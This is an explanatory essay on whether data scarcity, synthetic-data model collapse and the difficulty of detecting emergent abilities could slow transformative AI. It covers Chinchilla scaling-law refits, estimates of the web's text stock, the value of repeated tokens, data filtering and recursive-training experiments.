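# The data paradox and the detection of new abilities as obstacles to transformative AI

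## The argument and the ideas it needs

Two technical obstacles may stand between today's artificial intelligence and transformative AI, meaning AI with an effect on society comparable to that of the agricultural or industrial revolution. The first, the data paradox, is that developers need more real data than they can obtain, but the machine-made data they would use instead can make the model worse. The second is that a model may develop an unplanned ability without anyone noticing.

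*Can Transformative AI Shape a New Age for Our Civilization?* (López Lobo and Del Ser Lorente, 2024) lists the data paradox and the detection of new abilities among six "technical potholes" on the road to transformative AI. The other four are world modelling, energy and chips, the concentration of research in a few organisations, and unsettled questions in the theory of computation. The sections on detection (3.3.1) and data (3.3.2) fill only a few pages. They list considerations and cite other work but report no original measurements. That is not a fault in a survey, but support for each premise has to come from elsewhere.

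### What counts as transformative AI

The comparison with the two revolutions goes back to Karnofsky's *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016). He also gave a more detailed test, which an AI system can pass in any of three ways. It could do all the work of human scientists in developing a technology that then drives such a transition. It could perform, at roughly the cost of human labour, the tasks that in 2016 made up most full-time jobs or more than half of the world's wages. Or it could itself be the driving technology, as very advanced surveillance or autonomous weapons might be. Open Philanthropy, the grant-maker he wrote for, later published a short note stressing that it had in mind a larger change than people usually mean by a "4th industrial revolution".

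Transformative AI differs from human-level AI, which people define by comparing the machine with a person. Artificial general intelligence, in the definition Karnofsky quoted, is a machine that could perform any intellectual task a human can. A system would count as transformative if it read the scientific literature, formed hypotheses and designed experiments well enough to speed up technology on the scale of the Industrial Revolution, even if it were bad at many other tasks.

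Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2019), in *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, found the term "transformative AI" too loose and split it into three levels. Narrowly transformative AI would irreversibly change one domain, as nuclear weapons changed warfare. The middle level, which they call simply "transformative AI", would change most of life and society, as electricity did. "Radically transformative AI" would bring change on the scale of the agricultural or industrial revolution, which is what Karnofsky means by transformative AI. López Lobo and Del Ser Lorente cite this scheme but write only of "significant and far-reaching transformations across civilization", which could be either of the upper two levels. The difference matters because an obstacle could hold back change on the scale of the industrial revolution without holding back change on the scale of electricity.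 From here on, the term has Karnofsky's meaning.

### The data paradox as premises

Laid out in steps, the argument of López Lobo and Del Ser Lorente about data runs as follows.

1. A model needs abundant and varied real data, because it can generalise only as far as its training data represent the world.
2. Real data are in short supply. Some events are rare, privacy closes off some records, collection costs money, and access is difficult in specialised fields such as healthcare and autonomous driving.
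3. Developers must therefore fill the gap with synthetic data, meaning data that a model generates.
4. Repeated training on synthetic data compounds errors and strips out variety, until models do badly on real cases. Researchers call this decline model collapse.

If all four hold, using synthetic data to relieve the data shortage harms the models it was supposed to improve. Synthetic data can also enter training sets unintentionally, because machine-translated text is already common on the web and developers who scrape the web collect it with everything else.

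The joint between the last two steps looks weak to me-too-easily granted premises aside, because synthetic data change their role there.

The weak step in the argument is the move from filling a gap with synthetic data to training on synthetic data repeatedly. López Lobo and Del Ser Lorente recommend synthetic data as an addition to real data, but they describe collapse as the result of training on generated data "rather than real-world data". The paradox holds only if adding synthetic data does the same harm as replacing real data with it. The "therefore" in the third premise also leaves out other ways to make up a shortage, such as reusing real text or training on tasks that a program can mark. López Lobo and Del Ser Lorente end by asking for careful curation, so they claim only that synthetic data can ruin models, not that it necessarily will.

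### The detection argument as premises

The argument about new abilities starts from the theory of emergence, the study of systems whose behaviour goes beyond that of their parts.

1. When many parts interact, the whole can behave in ways that nobody could predict from the parts.
2. Large language models may be wholes of this kind, since researchers have reported abilities that appear as the models grow.
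3. Six difficulties hamper anyone who watches for such an ability.
4. A model may therefore have a new ability for some time before anyone knows of it.

The six difficulties carry most of the weight:

- Opacity: the inner workings of a model with billions of adjustable numbers are obscure even to its developers.
- Unintended origin: nobody programmed the ability, so nothing alerts developers to its presence.
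- Gradual onset: in its early form the ability hardly departs from expected behaviour.
- Tests built for known skills: standard tests measure abilities that their designers already had in mind.
- Delayed appearance: some abilities may show only after long training or long interaction.
- Confusion with noise: model output varies by chance, so observers may dismiss the first signs as errors.

Practically every trained neural network is opaque and has abilities that nobody intended, and these facts alone don't indicate how often an ability goes unnoticed. The problem with tests is easier to check, because researchers can re-examine a finished model for abilities that the first round of testing missed.

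López Lobo and Del Ser Lorente also describe new abilities as both abrupt and gradual. They write, reporting others' work, that language models "unexpectedly and abruptly exhibit new capabilities" with scale, but in their own list such capabilities "are likely to manifest incrementally". Both can be true, because an ability might grow slowly inside a model and still cross a test's threshold all at once, and they do mention the dispute over whether the jumps come from the tests. Developers would have to test often, at small steps of scale, to catch abrupt change. Gradual change is more hopeful for detection because a sensitive enough test could pick it up early. They also don't explain in the section why an unnoticed ability would delay transformative AI, rather than make it more dangerous.

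### How developers train and test a language model

A language model reads and writes tokens, units of text that are on average a little shorter than an English word. Its parameters are the numbers, often many billions, that training adjusts. In pre-training, the model predicts the next token over a very large corpus, and an algorithm slightly adjusts the parameters after each batch of predictions to make the right tokens more probable. In post-training, developers train the model further on instructions, demonstrations or rewards so that it answers questions and carries out tasks.

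Pre-training loss is the average error of a model's next-token predictions, so lower is better. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) explains that it is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct next token, averaged over the text. A loss of 1.97 per token corresponds to a typical probability of about 14 per cent for the correct token. Small differences compound over a passage, because a fall of ΔL per token multiplies the probability of an n-token text by e^(nΔL). A fall of 0.045 makes a 100-token passage about 90 times more probable.

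People rarely care about loss for its own sake. To find out what a model can do, they use benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks, and metrics, which are rules for scoring the answers. A metric that accepts only perfect answers gives no credit for an answer with nine of ten digits correct. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) measures models by their loss on text held back from training, but warns that loss can be an imperfect proxy for performance on tasks.

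### The Chinchilla law

A scaling law is a fitted formula that predicts loss from the size of the model, the data and the computing power. The best-known one comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. At the time, developers spent extra computing power mostly on larger models. Kaplan and colleagues had advised in 2020 that a tenfold budget should go into a model 5.5 times larger and only 1.8 times as many tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues trained over 400 models, from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, and concluded that model size and data should grow in equal proportion. They fitted this formula:

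L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, since no predictor can always know what a writer will put next. A/N^α is the loss added by the model's limited size, and B/D^β is the loss added by limited data. The published constants were E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

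The computation needed for training follows a rule of thumb, C = 6ND, where C counts arithmetic operations. Each parameter takes about two operations per token, a multiplication and an addition, when the model makes its prediction, and about four more when the algorithm works out the correction. With C fixed, a larger model must be trained on fewer tokens. The loss is lowest where αA/N^α equals βB/D^β. At that point, making the model slightly larger lowers the loss exactly as much as the matching cut in data raises it. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) repeats the derivation and shows why it gives a simple ratio of tokens to parameters. The two exponents are nearly equal, so the best N and the best D both grow roughly as the square root of C. With a hundred times the computation, the best model has about ten times the parameters and is trained on about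 ten times the text.

Hoffmann and colleagues tested the idea by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens, or 20 tokens per parameter. They compared it with Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters and was trained with about the same amount of computation on 300 billion tokens, just over one per parameter. On MMLU, a benchmark of exam questions in 57 subjects, Chinchilla scored 67.6 per cent and Gopher 60.0 per cent. Human forecasters had expected the best score to reach only 63.4 per cent by June 2023, more than a year after the test. Chinchilla had a lower loss than Gopher but did worse in four subjects, including college mathematics and formal logic, and the formula did not predict which subjects these would be.

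### How later fits changed the law

Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, refitted the formula to data points recovered from a chart in the original paper and got different constants. They found that the original fitting procedure had stopped too early, which the original team confirmed, and that rounding β from 0.2849 to 0.28 had added to the error. Their values are E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, B = 2085.43, α = 0.3478 and β = 0.3658, with wide uncertainty on B in particular.

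The correction matters for the data paradox because the error had overstated how much data models need. The original formula implied about 70 tokens per parameter, although Hoffmann and colleagues had used 20 for Chinchilla and their two other methods agreed with that figure. For a model with a trillion parameters, those two methods gave 21.2 and 26.5 trillion tokens, while the formula gave 94.1 trillion. The refitted formula gives about 20 tokens per parameter. Epoch AI's *Chinchilla Scaling* reports that a popular blog post illustrating how developers might be "running out of data" had relied on the faulty constants.

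The refitted constants still show what happens when a model grows and its data cannot. The table starts from Chinchilla.

| Parameters | Tokens | Penalty for size | Penalty for data | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.081 | 0.075 | 1.974 |
| 700 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.037 | 0.075 | 1.929 |
| 7 trillion | 1.4 trillion | 0.016 | 0.075 | 1.909 |
| Unlimited | 1.4 trillion | 0 | 0.075 | 1.892 |
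| 700 billion | 14 trillion | 0.037 | 0.032 | 1.886 |

With the text fixed, the first tenfold increase in model size lowers the loss by 0.045 and the second by only 0.020. No model trained on that text, however large, gets below a loss of 1.892. A model of 700 billion parameters trained on ten times as much text does, and it takes no more compute to train than a model of 7 trillion parameters on the original amount. At 1.4 trillion tokens, the penalty for limited data is 0.075 with the refitted constants, roughly half the 0.142 given by the original, unrounded constants.

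Other fits give different numbers. *Neural Scaling Universality* (2026) estimates 60 tokens per parameter, give or take 38, from the Pythia family of models. *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (2026) reports a constant A of about 4.3 million under one experimental design and about 239 under another, on the same Wikipedia text. Refitting can even reverse the advice on what to do when text is scarce. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* favoured smaller models and more passes over the text, but *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) refits the underlying formula to the earlier work's single-pass runs and favours larger models. Twenty tokens per parameter is best taken as a historical rule of thumb for one kind of training. It minimises training compute alone, and a developer who expects heavy use has reason to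 train a smaller model on far more text, because a smaller model takes less compute to run.

The formula also treats every token as equal. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that two corpora of the same length can differ in coverage, duplication, difficulty and relevance to the task. This matters for López Lobo and Del Ser Lorente's argument because their examples of scarce data (rare events and medical records) are mostly gaps in coverage. More web text would raise D but might do nothing to fill those gaps.

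The original formula also has no term for synthetic data, because D counts only fresh tokens that the model sees once. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) adds one by replacing D with D + ηD′, where D′ counts repeated, paraphrased or generated tokens and η, between 0 and 1, is how much such a token contributes relative to a fresh one. If η stays well above zero, developers can use more computing power to make up for part of the data shortage, but if it falls to zero, the extra tokens are useless. Because η cannot be negative, the formula cannot represent synthetic text making a model worse, so evidence for that claim has to come from a different kind of experiment.

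## How much human text there is and how fast models use it

Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) distinguishes three ways in which real data can be in short supply. A developer may lack quantity, which is more text of a kind it already has, such as Wikipedia articles. It may lack quality, which is data that demonstrate the same skills at a higher level, such as step-by-step expert solutions to hard mathematics problems. Or it may lack coverage, which is data about skills missing from its corpus, such as how to operate the machines in a factory. Forecasts that developers will run out of data are about quantity, whereas most of López Lobo and Del Ser Lorente's examples are gaps in coverage. A shortage of quantity doesn't imply a shortage of coverage, or the reverse.

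### Counting the web

The usual source for the quantity of text is *Will we run out of data?* by Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2022, revised 2024). Nobody has a list of all web pages, so they estimated the number in Google's index. They picked 100 words, some common and some rare, and measured how often each occurs in RefinedWeb, a large collection of cleaned web documents. Then they looked up how many results Google reports for each word. If a word occurs in one document out of a hundred and Google reports 2.5 billion pages containing it, the index holds about 250 billion pages. The estimates from the 100 words varied widely, with a median of 250 billion pages and a 95 per cent interval from 100 billion to 1.2 trillion.

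Villalobos and colleagues estimated the length of a web page from Common Crawl, a free archive that is the starting point for most open training corpora. Its average page has about 7,000 bytes of plain text, and a token takes up about 4 bytes. Combining these figures with the central estimate of the number of pages gives about 440 trillion tokens. Villalobos and colleagues report 510 trillion, with an interval from 130 to 2,100 trillion. Their figure is presumably higher because they simulated many combinations of the uncertain inputs and took the median.

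As a check, they also calculated the amount of text from the number of people online. They estimated that users uploaded between 180 and 500 trillion tokens in 2024, and adding up all earlier years gave 3,100 trillion. That total includes closed platforms that search engines cannot reach, so it is only an upper bound on the indexed web.

Villalobos and colleagues adjusted the raw count in two ways to estimate the effective stock, the amount of text that is useful for training. The first adjustment was for quality. Much web text is poor, and one team they cite got its best model by keeping only about a tenth of the raw crawl. From such results, they concluded that developers can use 10 to 40 per cent of web text after removing duplicates. The second was for reuse, because a model can learn from the same text more than once. Published work suggested that reuse could multiply the effective amount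 by 3 to 15, but they lowered the upper figure to 5 because reaching 15 would take a wasteful number of passes over the text.

Keeping 20 per cent of the 510 trillion raw tokens and applying a multiplier of 4 gives about 400 trillion, roughly the figure in the paper. Epoch AI, the research institute where Villalobos and most of his co-authors worked, rounds differently in its summary and gives 300 trillion, with a 90 per cent interval from 100 to 1,000 trillion. The difference is small next to the interval. The 300 trillion already includes reuse, and the distinct text of adequate quality comes to perhaps 100 trillion tokens.

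It would be wrong to treat any of these figures as a census.

Google may prune its index to a fixed size, which would explain why the index has hardly grown in a decade. A page count also cannot separate human writing from machine output. If Common Crawl overrepresents English, as one survey of web languages suggests, the true total could be 2.25 times larger. In 2022, Epoch AI predicted that high-quality text would run out by 2024, based on an estimated stock of about 10 trillion tokens. It later raised that estimate fivefold because other researchers had shown that well-filtered web text can beat curated collections, and by a further factor of two to five because models can be trained on the same text more than once.

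### What developers say they use

*DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on a model family that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in April 2026, describes a pre-training corpus of more than 32 trillion tokens, about a tenth of the effective stock. If those tokens are all distinct, the better comparison is with the usable web's 100 trillion distinct tokens, and the corpus is already about a third that size. *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026) reports 20.7 trillion tokens for a mid-sized model, but that total includes large-scale synthetic data, so the human part is smaller.

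Villalobos and colleagues found that training sets had grown about 2.4-fold a year and estimated that the largest in 2024 contained around 10 trillion tokens. At that rate, the largest would have reached about 58 trillion by 2026. Meta's Llama 3 used 15 trillion in 2024, and DeepSeek used 32 trillion two years later, an increase of only about 1.5-fold a year. Two models from different companies are too few to establish a trend, and several of the companies with the largest budgets keep the size of their training sets secret. Still, there is no sign in the published figures that demand is exceeding the forecast.

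DeepSeek trained its larger V4 model on far more text than the Chinchilla rule of 20 tokens per parameter would suggest. The model has 1.6 trillion parameters but activates only 49 billion of them for each token (DeepSeek, 2026). If training used each of the 32 trillion tokens once, it took about 6 × 49 billion × 32 trillion, or 9.4 × 10^24, operations. For that much compute, the rule calls for 5.6 trillion tokens. DeepSeek used nearly six times as many, about 650 for each active parameter. The comparison is rough because Hoffmann and colleagues fitted their rule to models that use every parameter for every token. Counting all 1.6 trillion parameters, DeepSeek used 20 tokens per parameter, which matches the rule.

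Developers call this overtraining. It lowers the cost of running a model, but it uses up text faster.

### When demand would reach the stock

Villalobos and colleagues averaged two projections of demand, giving each equal weight. One continues the 2.4-fold yearly growth. The other calculates the number of training tokens, D, from the available computing power, C, using C = 6ND, where N is the number of parameters. With 20 tokens per parameter, N = D/20, so D = √(20C/6). From the combined projection, they expect a single training run to need the whole effective stock in 2028, and Epoch AI gives an 80 per cent interval from 2026 to 2032.

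A training run of 5 × 10^26 operations illustrates the second method. The formula gives about 41 trillion tokens and a model of about 2 trillion parameters. A run that needs 300 trillion tokens uses 7.3 times as much text and 54 times as much compute, since compute grows with the square of the text. If the compute for the largest runs grows fivefold a year, runs will reach that size in about two and a half years. The table repeats the calculation for other sizes of the stock of text and other degrees of overtraining, including DeepSeek's 650 tokens per active parameter.

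| Tokens per parameter | Tokens for 5 × 10^26 operations | Years to 100 trillion | Years to 300 trillion | Years to 1,000 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 41 trillion | 1.1 | 2.5 | 4.0 |
| 100 | 91 trillion | 0.1 | 1.5 | 3.0 |
| 650 | 233 trillion | already past | 0.3 | 1.8 |

Fivefold overtraining (100 tokens per parameter) brings forward the date when the stock of human text runs out by one year, as Villalobos and colleagues also found. Epoch AI's summary adds that with hundredfold overtraining, developers would have used up the stock by 2025. The published corpora show no sign of this. DeepSeek overtrained heavily but still needed only 32 trillion tokens, because its compute budget was modest.

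The date when training runs use up the stock of human text depends little on the size of the stock. Ten times as much text would be enough for a training run with a hundred times the compute, and if compute grows fivefold a year, it reaches that level in less than three years. So if the count of web pages is off by a factor of two, the date moves by less than a year.

They depend much more on the growth of compute. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, use growth of fourfold a year for compute and 3 per cent a year for web text. At those rates, the two and a half years become almost three. Shortages of chips or electricity could slow the growth of compute further. The calculation also assumes that the whole compute budget goes into pre-training. A developer who spends half of it on post-training needs about 30 per cent less text for pre-training. Better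 algorithms could also let a model learn more from each token, and 20 tokens per parameter would then overstate what it needs.

After using all the available human text, developers could still make progress for a while by enlarging their models and training them on the same text. Epoch AI estimates that this could bring gains equivalent to up to a further hundredfold increase in compute before they level off, but Villalobos and colleagues calculate that it would take between a hundred and a thousand times more compute.

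### What a second reading is worth

Reuse is already part of the 300 trillion, so the estimate is only as good as the evidence on repetition. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* supplied most of that evidence in 2023. In one comparison, *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* reports on a model of 8.7 billion parameters that made four passes over 44 billion tokens. Its loss was only 0.5 per cent higher than that of the same model after one pass over 178 billion different tokens. From many such runs came a formula that replaces D in the Chinchilla law with an effective amount of text, D′:

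D′ = U + U·R*·(1 − e^(−R/R*))

U is the number of distinct tokens and R is the number of repeats, which is one less than the number of passes. R*, about 15, sets how quickly repeats lose their value. When R is small, the bracket is close to R/R* and D′ is close to U(1 + R), so repeated text counts almost as much as new text. As R grows, the bracket approaches 1 and D′ approaches a ceiling of 16 times U. For 10 trillion distinct tokens the formula gives these values:

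| Passes | Tokens processed | Effective tokens | Average value of a repeated token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 trillion | 10 trillion | – |
| 4 | 40 trillion | 37 trillion | 0.91 |
| 16 | 160 trillion | 105 trillion | 0.63 |
| 40 | 400 trillion | 149 trillion | 0.36 |
| Unlimited | Unlimited | 160 trillion | 0 |

Training a model for 40 passes over the same text instead of 4 takes ten times the compute and yields four times the effective text. By the fortieth pass, a repeated token is worth about 8 per cent of a new one.

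Even that is too generous, because the formula assumes that further repeats can become useless but never harmful. A real model can overfit, meaning it memorises its training text and gets worse at predicting anything else. The 2023 paper acknowledges this, noting that the formula underestimates the loss of runs that went wrong, such as those with 44 passes. So the 149 trillion in the table is best read as an upper limit.

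Since 2025, researchers have measured the harm from repeating text. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* keeps the Chinchilla law and adds a penalty, which in its simplest form is P·R·N/U. The penalty rises with the number of repeats (R) and the size of the model (N) and falls with the amount of distinct text (U). In a test with 500 million distinct tokens and a fixed compute budget, the 2023 formula gave an optimum of 950 million parameters and seven passes over the data. The new formula gave 2.2 billion parameters and three passes, and the resulting model predicted held-out text better.

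Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, trained models on fresh text and on repeated text and measured how much fresh text would have given the same loss, rather than relying on a fitted formula. A token in the second pass was worth between 0.87 and 1.02 fresh tokens. The average value of repeated tokens fell to half that of fresh ones after about four or five passes for models trained on up to 20 tokens per parameter, and after about ten passes at 300 tokens per parameter. Under the 2023 formula, this happens after about 25 passes. In about a quarter of the runs where they could make the comparison, the model ended up worse than if it had stopped after one pass.

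These results weaken the stock estimate less than they seem to. If a repeated token is worth half a fresh one, five passes triple the effective text and ten passes multiply it by 5.5. Villalobos and colleagues assumed a multiplier between 3 and 5, so their allowance for reuse holds up reasonably well, even though the formula behind it overestimated the value of heavy repetition.

The best number of passes also depends on whether the amount of text grows with the model. When Chai and Xiong gave every model the same distinct text, loss was lowest at about 15 passes for a model of 127 million parameters and at about 4 for one of 2 billion. When they increased the text along with the model's size, the best number hardly changed. Finishing all the repeats of one portion before starting the next gave a much higher loss than spreading them out. *Larger Datasets Can Be Repeated More* (2025) uses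 a simple statistical model to give a theoretical reason to expect that the useful number of passes grows with the logarithm of the dataset's size. Small experiments would then slightly underestimate how many passes are useful for a corpus of trillions of tokens.

Developers can also change the training itself. Weight decay pulls parameters towards zero, which discourages memorising, and *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* found that raising it tenfold cut the penalty for repetition by about 70 per cent. Kim and colleagues, working with only 200 million tokens, found that their largest models did best with about 30 times the usual weight decay. They then trained several models separately and averaged their predictions, which is called ensembling. They estimated that the standard recipe would need 5.17 times as much text to match the result, however much compute it had.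 They also trained one small model to imitate an ensemble of eight, and it kept 83 per cent of the benefit.

A fivefold saving would stretch the supply of text as much as all the reuse in the stock estimate. But 200 million tokens is one fifty-thousandth of 10 trillion, and the claim that the saving persists at larger scale is an extrapolation. Papers also disagree on how to use a large compute budget. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* recommends fewer passes as compute grows, while Chai and Xiong recommend increasing both the number of passes and the model size until the loss stops improving. *Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling* (2026) criticises earlier prescriptions for holding training settings fixed across scales, which may explain some of the disagreement. Rewriting documents with a language model can also stretch a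 fixed corpus, and Roberts, Ahmed and colleagues report gains from this in *Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints* (2026).

### Why the best filter depends on compute

The other adjustment in the stock estimate was for quality. A raw crawl is full of menus, advertisements, duplicates and other junk. Developers remove some of it with simple rules, then score the remaining documents, often with a small model trained to recognise good text, and keep only those above a threshold. The JoyAI pipeline blocks malicious sites, keeps documents that a classifier confidently identifies as English or Chinese, and uses specially trained language models to cut advertisements and navigation bars line by line. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes filtering out poor machine translation and the output of weaker models.

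A strict filter leaves better text but less of it, so a developer with a large budget must repeat it more often. *Scaling Laws for Data Filtering* (2024) tested the effect of this repetition on models that learn to match images with captions. It compared training on a pool of 128 million image-caption pairs with training on only the best tenth. After 128 million training examples, the filtered data gave accuracy 7.5 per cent higher on average over 18 tasks. After about 450 million, the unfiltered pool gave higher accuracy. By then the model trained on filtered data had seen each pair about 35 times, and repeating a good pair taught it less than a new pair of mediocre quality would have.

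Later work found a similar pattern in language models and showed that repetition was not the only cause. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) compared filters that kept 3, 10, 30 or 100 per cent of a corpus, with each model reading its text only once. Keeping 3 per cent worked best at 10^20 operations and 30 per cent at 10^23, possibly because larger models can learn from noisy but varied text that would only hinder a small one. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) goes further, concluding from experiments with scarce data and plentiful compute that it is eventually best not to filter at all.

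Two papers offer evidence on the other side. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025) found no clear relation between compute and the best threshold once it allowed for noise in the results, and suggests that the opposite finding relied on extrapolation. In *Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions*, Fang, Pouransari and colleagues (2025) found that up to ten passes over a strictly filtered dataset can beat one pass over a dataset ten times larger, if the developer adjusts the training recipe. This is consistent with the image-caption result, where the filtered data lost its lead only after about 35 passes. Strict filtering seems to help while the number of passes stays low, and the point at which it stops helping depends on the filter and the recipe.

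This means the usable share of the web in the stock estimate isn't fixed. The 10 to 40 per cent range came from experiments at 2023 compute budgets. If larger training runs can benefit from text that would harm smaller ones, the effective stock grows with compute, though each added token helps less than the ones before it.

### Text outside the public web

Public web pages are only part of what people write. Villalobos and colleagues put closed platforms such as Facebook and messaging apps at about 1,000 trillion tokens each, and calculated that using all this text would delay the date when training data runs out by about a year and a half. The estimate is very rough. They divided the text on a platform by its share of internet traffic, which gave 3,000 trillion tokens starting from Facebook and 140 trillion starting from Reddit. Few developers could use much of this text, because it belongs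 to competing companies, its authors never agreed to its use for training, and most of it is chat.

Images and video look more plentiful. Villalobos and colleagues count an image or a second of video as 30 tokens, and estimate about 300 trillion tokens of images and 1,350 trillion of video. The video figure seems too low on their own assumptions. They give 100 trillion tokens for YouTube before scaling up to the whole internet, but 500 hours uploaded every minute for ten years, at 30 tokens a second, come to about 280 trillion. Correcting this would bring the total to about 4,000 trillion, but it would postpone the date by less than three years, and only if a language model learned as much from a second of video as from 30 tokens of text. If the useful part is mainly the speech, ten years of YouTube contain at most about 50 trillion tokens.

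Paying people to write more can't solve the shortage of text. Ten million people typing for eight hours a day would produce about 70 trillion words in a year and cost hundreds of billions of dollars. Paying people could help fill gaps in what the text covers, because a modest number of good examples may be enough to teach a missing skill. For example, the web has many finished spreadsheets but few records of how an expert made them. Forethought cites reports that OpenAI has paid former investment bankers to build financial models as training demonstrations.

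Some of the public web is closing to AI developers. A site can use a file called robots.txt to tell crawlers which pages to avoid, and its terms of service can forbid AI training. *Consent in Crisis* (Longpre et al., 2024) audited 14,000 web domains that feed common training corpora. It found that within a year robots.txt had put off limits about 5 per cent of the tokens in C4, a widely used web corpus, and at least 28 per cent of those from the most actively maintained and important sources. Terms of service restricted 45 per cent of the whole corpus. In July 2025 Cloudflare, which handles traffic for about a fifth of all websites, began blocking AI crawlers by default for new customers.

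If 45 per cent of the effective stock disappeared, the date in the worked example would move about nine months earlier. The immediate loss would be smaller than that, because robots.txt works only if crawlers cooperate and developers still have their earlier crawls. But old crawls contain no new text, and the sites that close first tend to be the ones that people keep up to date, so the closures reduce quality and coverage more than quantity. Developers can pay to regain some of the access. DeepSeek, for example, lists public web text and data licensed from outside providers as its two main sources for pre-training.

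## Synthetic text and model collapse

A developer who runs short of human text can have a language model write more. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, *Nature*, 2024) is the best-known work that López Lobo and Del Ser Lorente cite for the danger of model collapse. It describes collapse as a process over generations of models, in which one model's output becomes part of the next model's training data. In early collapse, the models lose rare content. In late collapse, their output has little in common with the original text and often varies much less.

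### The language-model experiment

Shumailov and colleagues started with OPT-125m, a small pre-trained language model from Meta with 125 million parameters. They trained it further on wikitext2, a collection of Wikipedia articles, and then used it to generate an artificial dataset of the same size. For every block of 64 tokens, the model generated the next 64. They trained the next model on this dataset, used it to generate another, and so on.

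They measured the result with perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss. A model with a perplexity of 20 is as unsure of the next token as if it had to choose among 20 equally likely ones. When they discarded the Wikipedia text after the first generation, perplexity on real articles rose from 20 to 28. This is a 0.34 increase in loss, more than seven times the reduction from a tenfold larger model in the worked example for the Chinchilla law. Even so, the later models predicted Wikipedia far better than OPT-125m did before any extra training, with a perplexity of 115.

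In a second version, they put a random 10 per cent of the original data into the training set at each generation and found only minor degradation. They also trained for ten passes instead of five, so the original data may not account for all the improvement.

Average perplexity does not capture every change in the output. Later models produced more text that was likely under the first model, but also some that the first model would hardly ever have produced. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the first model continued with church architecture, while the ninth generation listed jackrabbits with tails of different colours. Penalising repeats made the models worse and doubled their perplexity, so repetitive phrasing was not the cause.

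Two design choices limit what the experiment shows about large models. Shumailov and colleagues only fine-tuned an existing model, citing the carbon emissions of training from scratch, although their question was about future models that learn most of what they know from the web. They also generated the text with beam search, which looks for the most probable continuations instead of drawing tokens at random. Beam search favours common phrasing from the first generation on, so it probably made variety disappear faster than random sampling would have.

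### Why rare content goes first

Shumailov and colleagues attribute collapse mainly to sampling error. A finite sample never matches its source exactly, and each generation of models inherits the errors of earlier ones. Limits in what a model can represent and in how it learns can make collapse worse.

The simplest example is a Gaussian, or bell curve, which a mean and a variance describe completely. Draw n numbers from a Gaussian with mean μ and variance σ², fit a new Gaussian to them, draw n numbers from that, and repeat. The maximum-likelihood estimate of the variance, meaning the value that makes the observed numbers most probable, is

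s² = (1/n) Σ(xᵢ − x̄)²

where x̄ is the average of the sample. This estimate is slightly too small on average, because x̄ comes from the same numbers and lies closer to them than μ does:

Σ(xᵢ − x̄)² = Σ(xᵢ − μ)² − n(x̄ − μ)²

The first term on the right has an expected value of nσ² and the second has an expected value of σ², so the expected value of s² is σ²(n − 1)/n. With 100 samples per generation, the expected variance falls by 1 per cent each generation. After 100 generations it is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent, of the original.

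Dividing by n − 1 instead of n removes the bias, so the expected variance stays at σ² in every generation. Shumailov and colleagues nevertheless prove that the variance goes to zero with probability 1. Each generation multiplies the variance by a random factor that averages 1, but a fall of 10 per cent followed by a rise of 10 per cent leaves 99 per cent of the original. A few runs with very large variance keep the average at σ² while the variance in a typical run shrinks. With 100 samples per generation and the corrected estimate, a typical run retains about 36 per cent of its variance after 100 generations. With the maximum-likelihood estimate it retains about 13 per cent, compared with an average of 37 per cent across runs. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) argues that developers should care about what happens in a single run, because nobody can afford to train many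 sequences of large models and average them.

This kind of collapse is slow when samples are large. Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024) show in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* that the spread of a Gaussian vanishes after roughly n generations of n samples each. With a million samples per generation, it would keep most of its spread for more generations than anyone is likely to train.

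Words are more vulnerable, because a corpus of any size contains some that occur only a few times. If a word should appear k times on average in the next corpus, the probability that it doesn't appear at all is about e^(−k). That is 37 per cent for a word expected once, 5 per cent for one expected three times, and less than 0.01 per cent for one expected ten times. A model that copies the word frequencies of its training data gives a missing word a probability of zero, so the word can never return. Suresh and colleagues found that the time until a model forgets a word is roughly proportional to how often the word occurred in the original corpus, so a word that occurs 100 times lasts about ten times as long as one that occurs 10 times. Real language models are less likely to lose words than this calculation suggests, because they leave some probability for words they have rarely or never seen.

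The same applies to unusual facts, minority dialects and rare events, so a model trained only on its predecessors' output would first lose content that is already scarce.

The proofs cover only the case in which every new dataset comes entirely from the latest model. The general set-up also lets each dataset include shares of the previous dataset and the original data, but Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2025) clarified in *Author Correction* that the theory sets both shares to zero.

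### Adding synthetic data to real data

Developers rarely throw away their old data. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, therefore compared replacing the training data at each generation with adding to it. They trained language models of 9 to 125 million parameters from scratch on TinyStories, a set of simple children's stories. Each model then wrote a new collection of the same size. Loss on the original kind of story rose with every generation when the new collection replaced the previous data, but stayed level or fell when it was added to all the earlier data.

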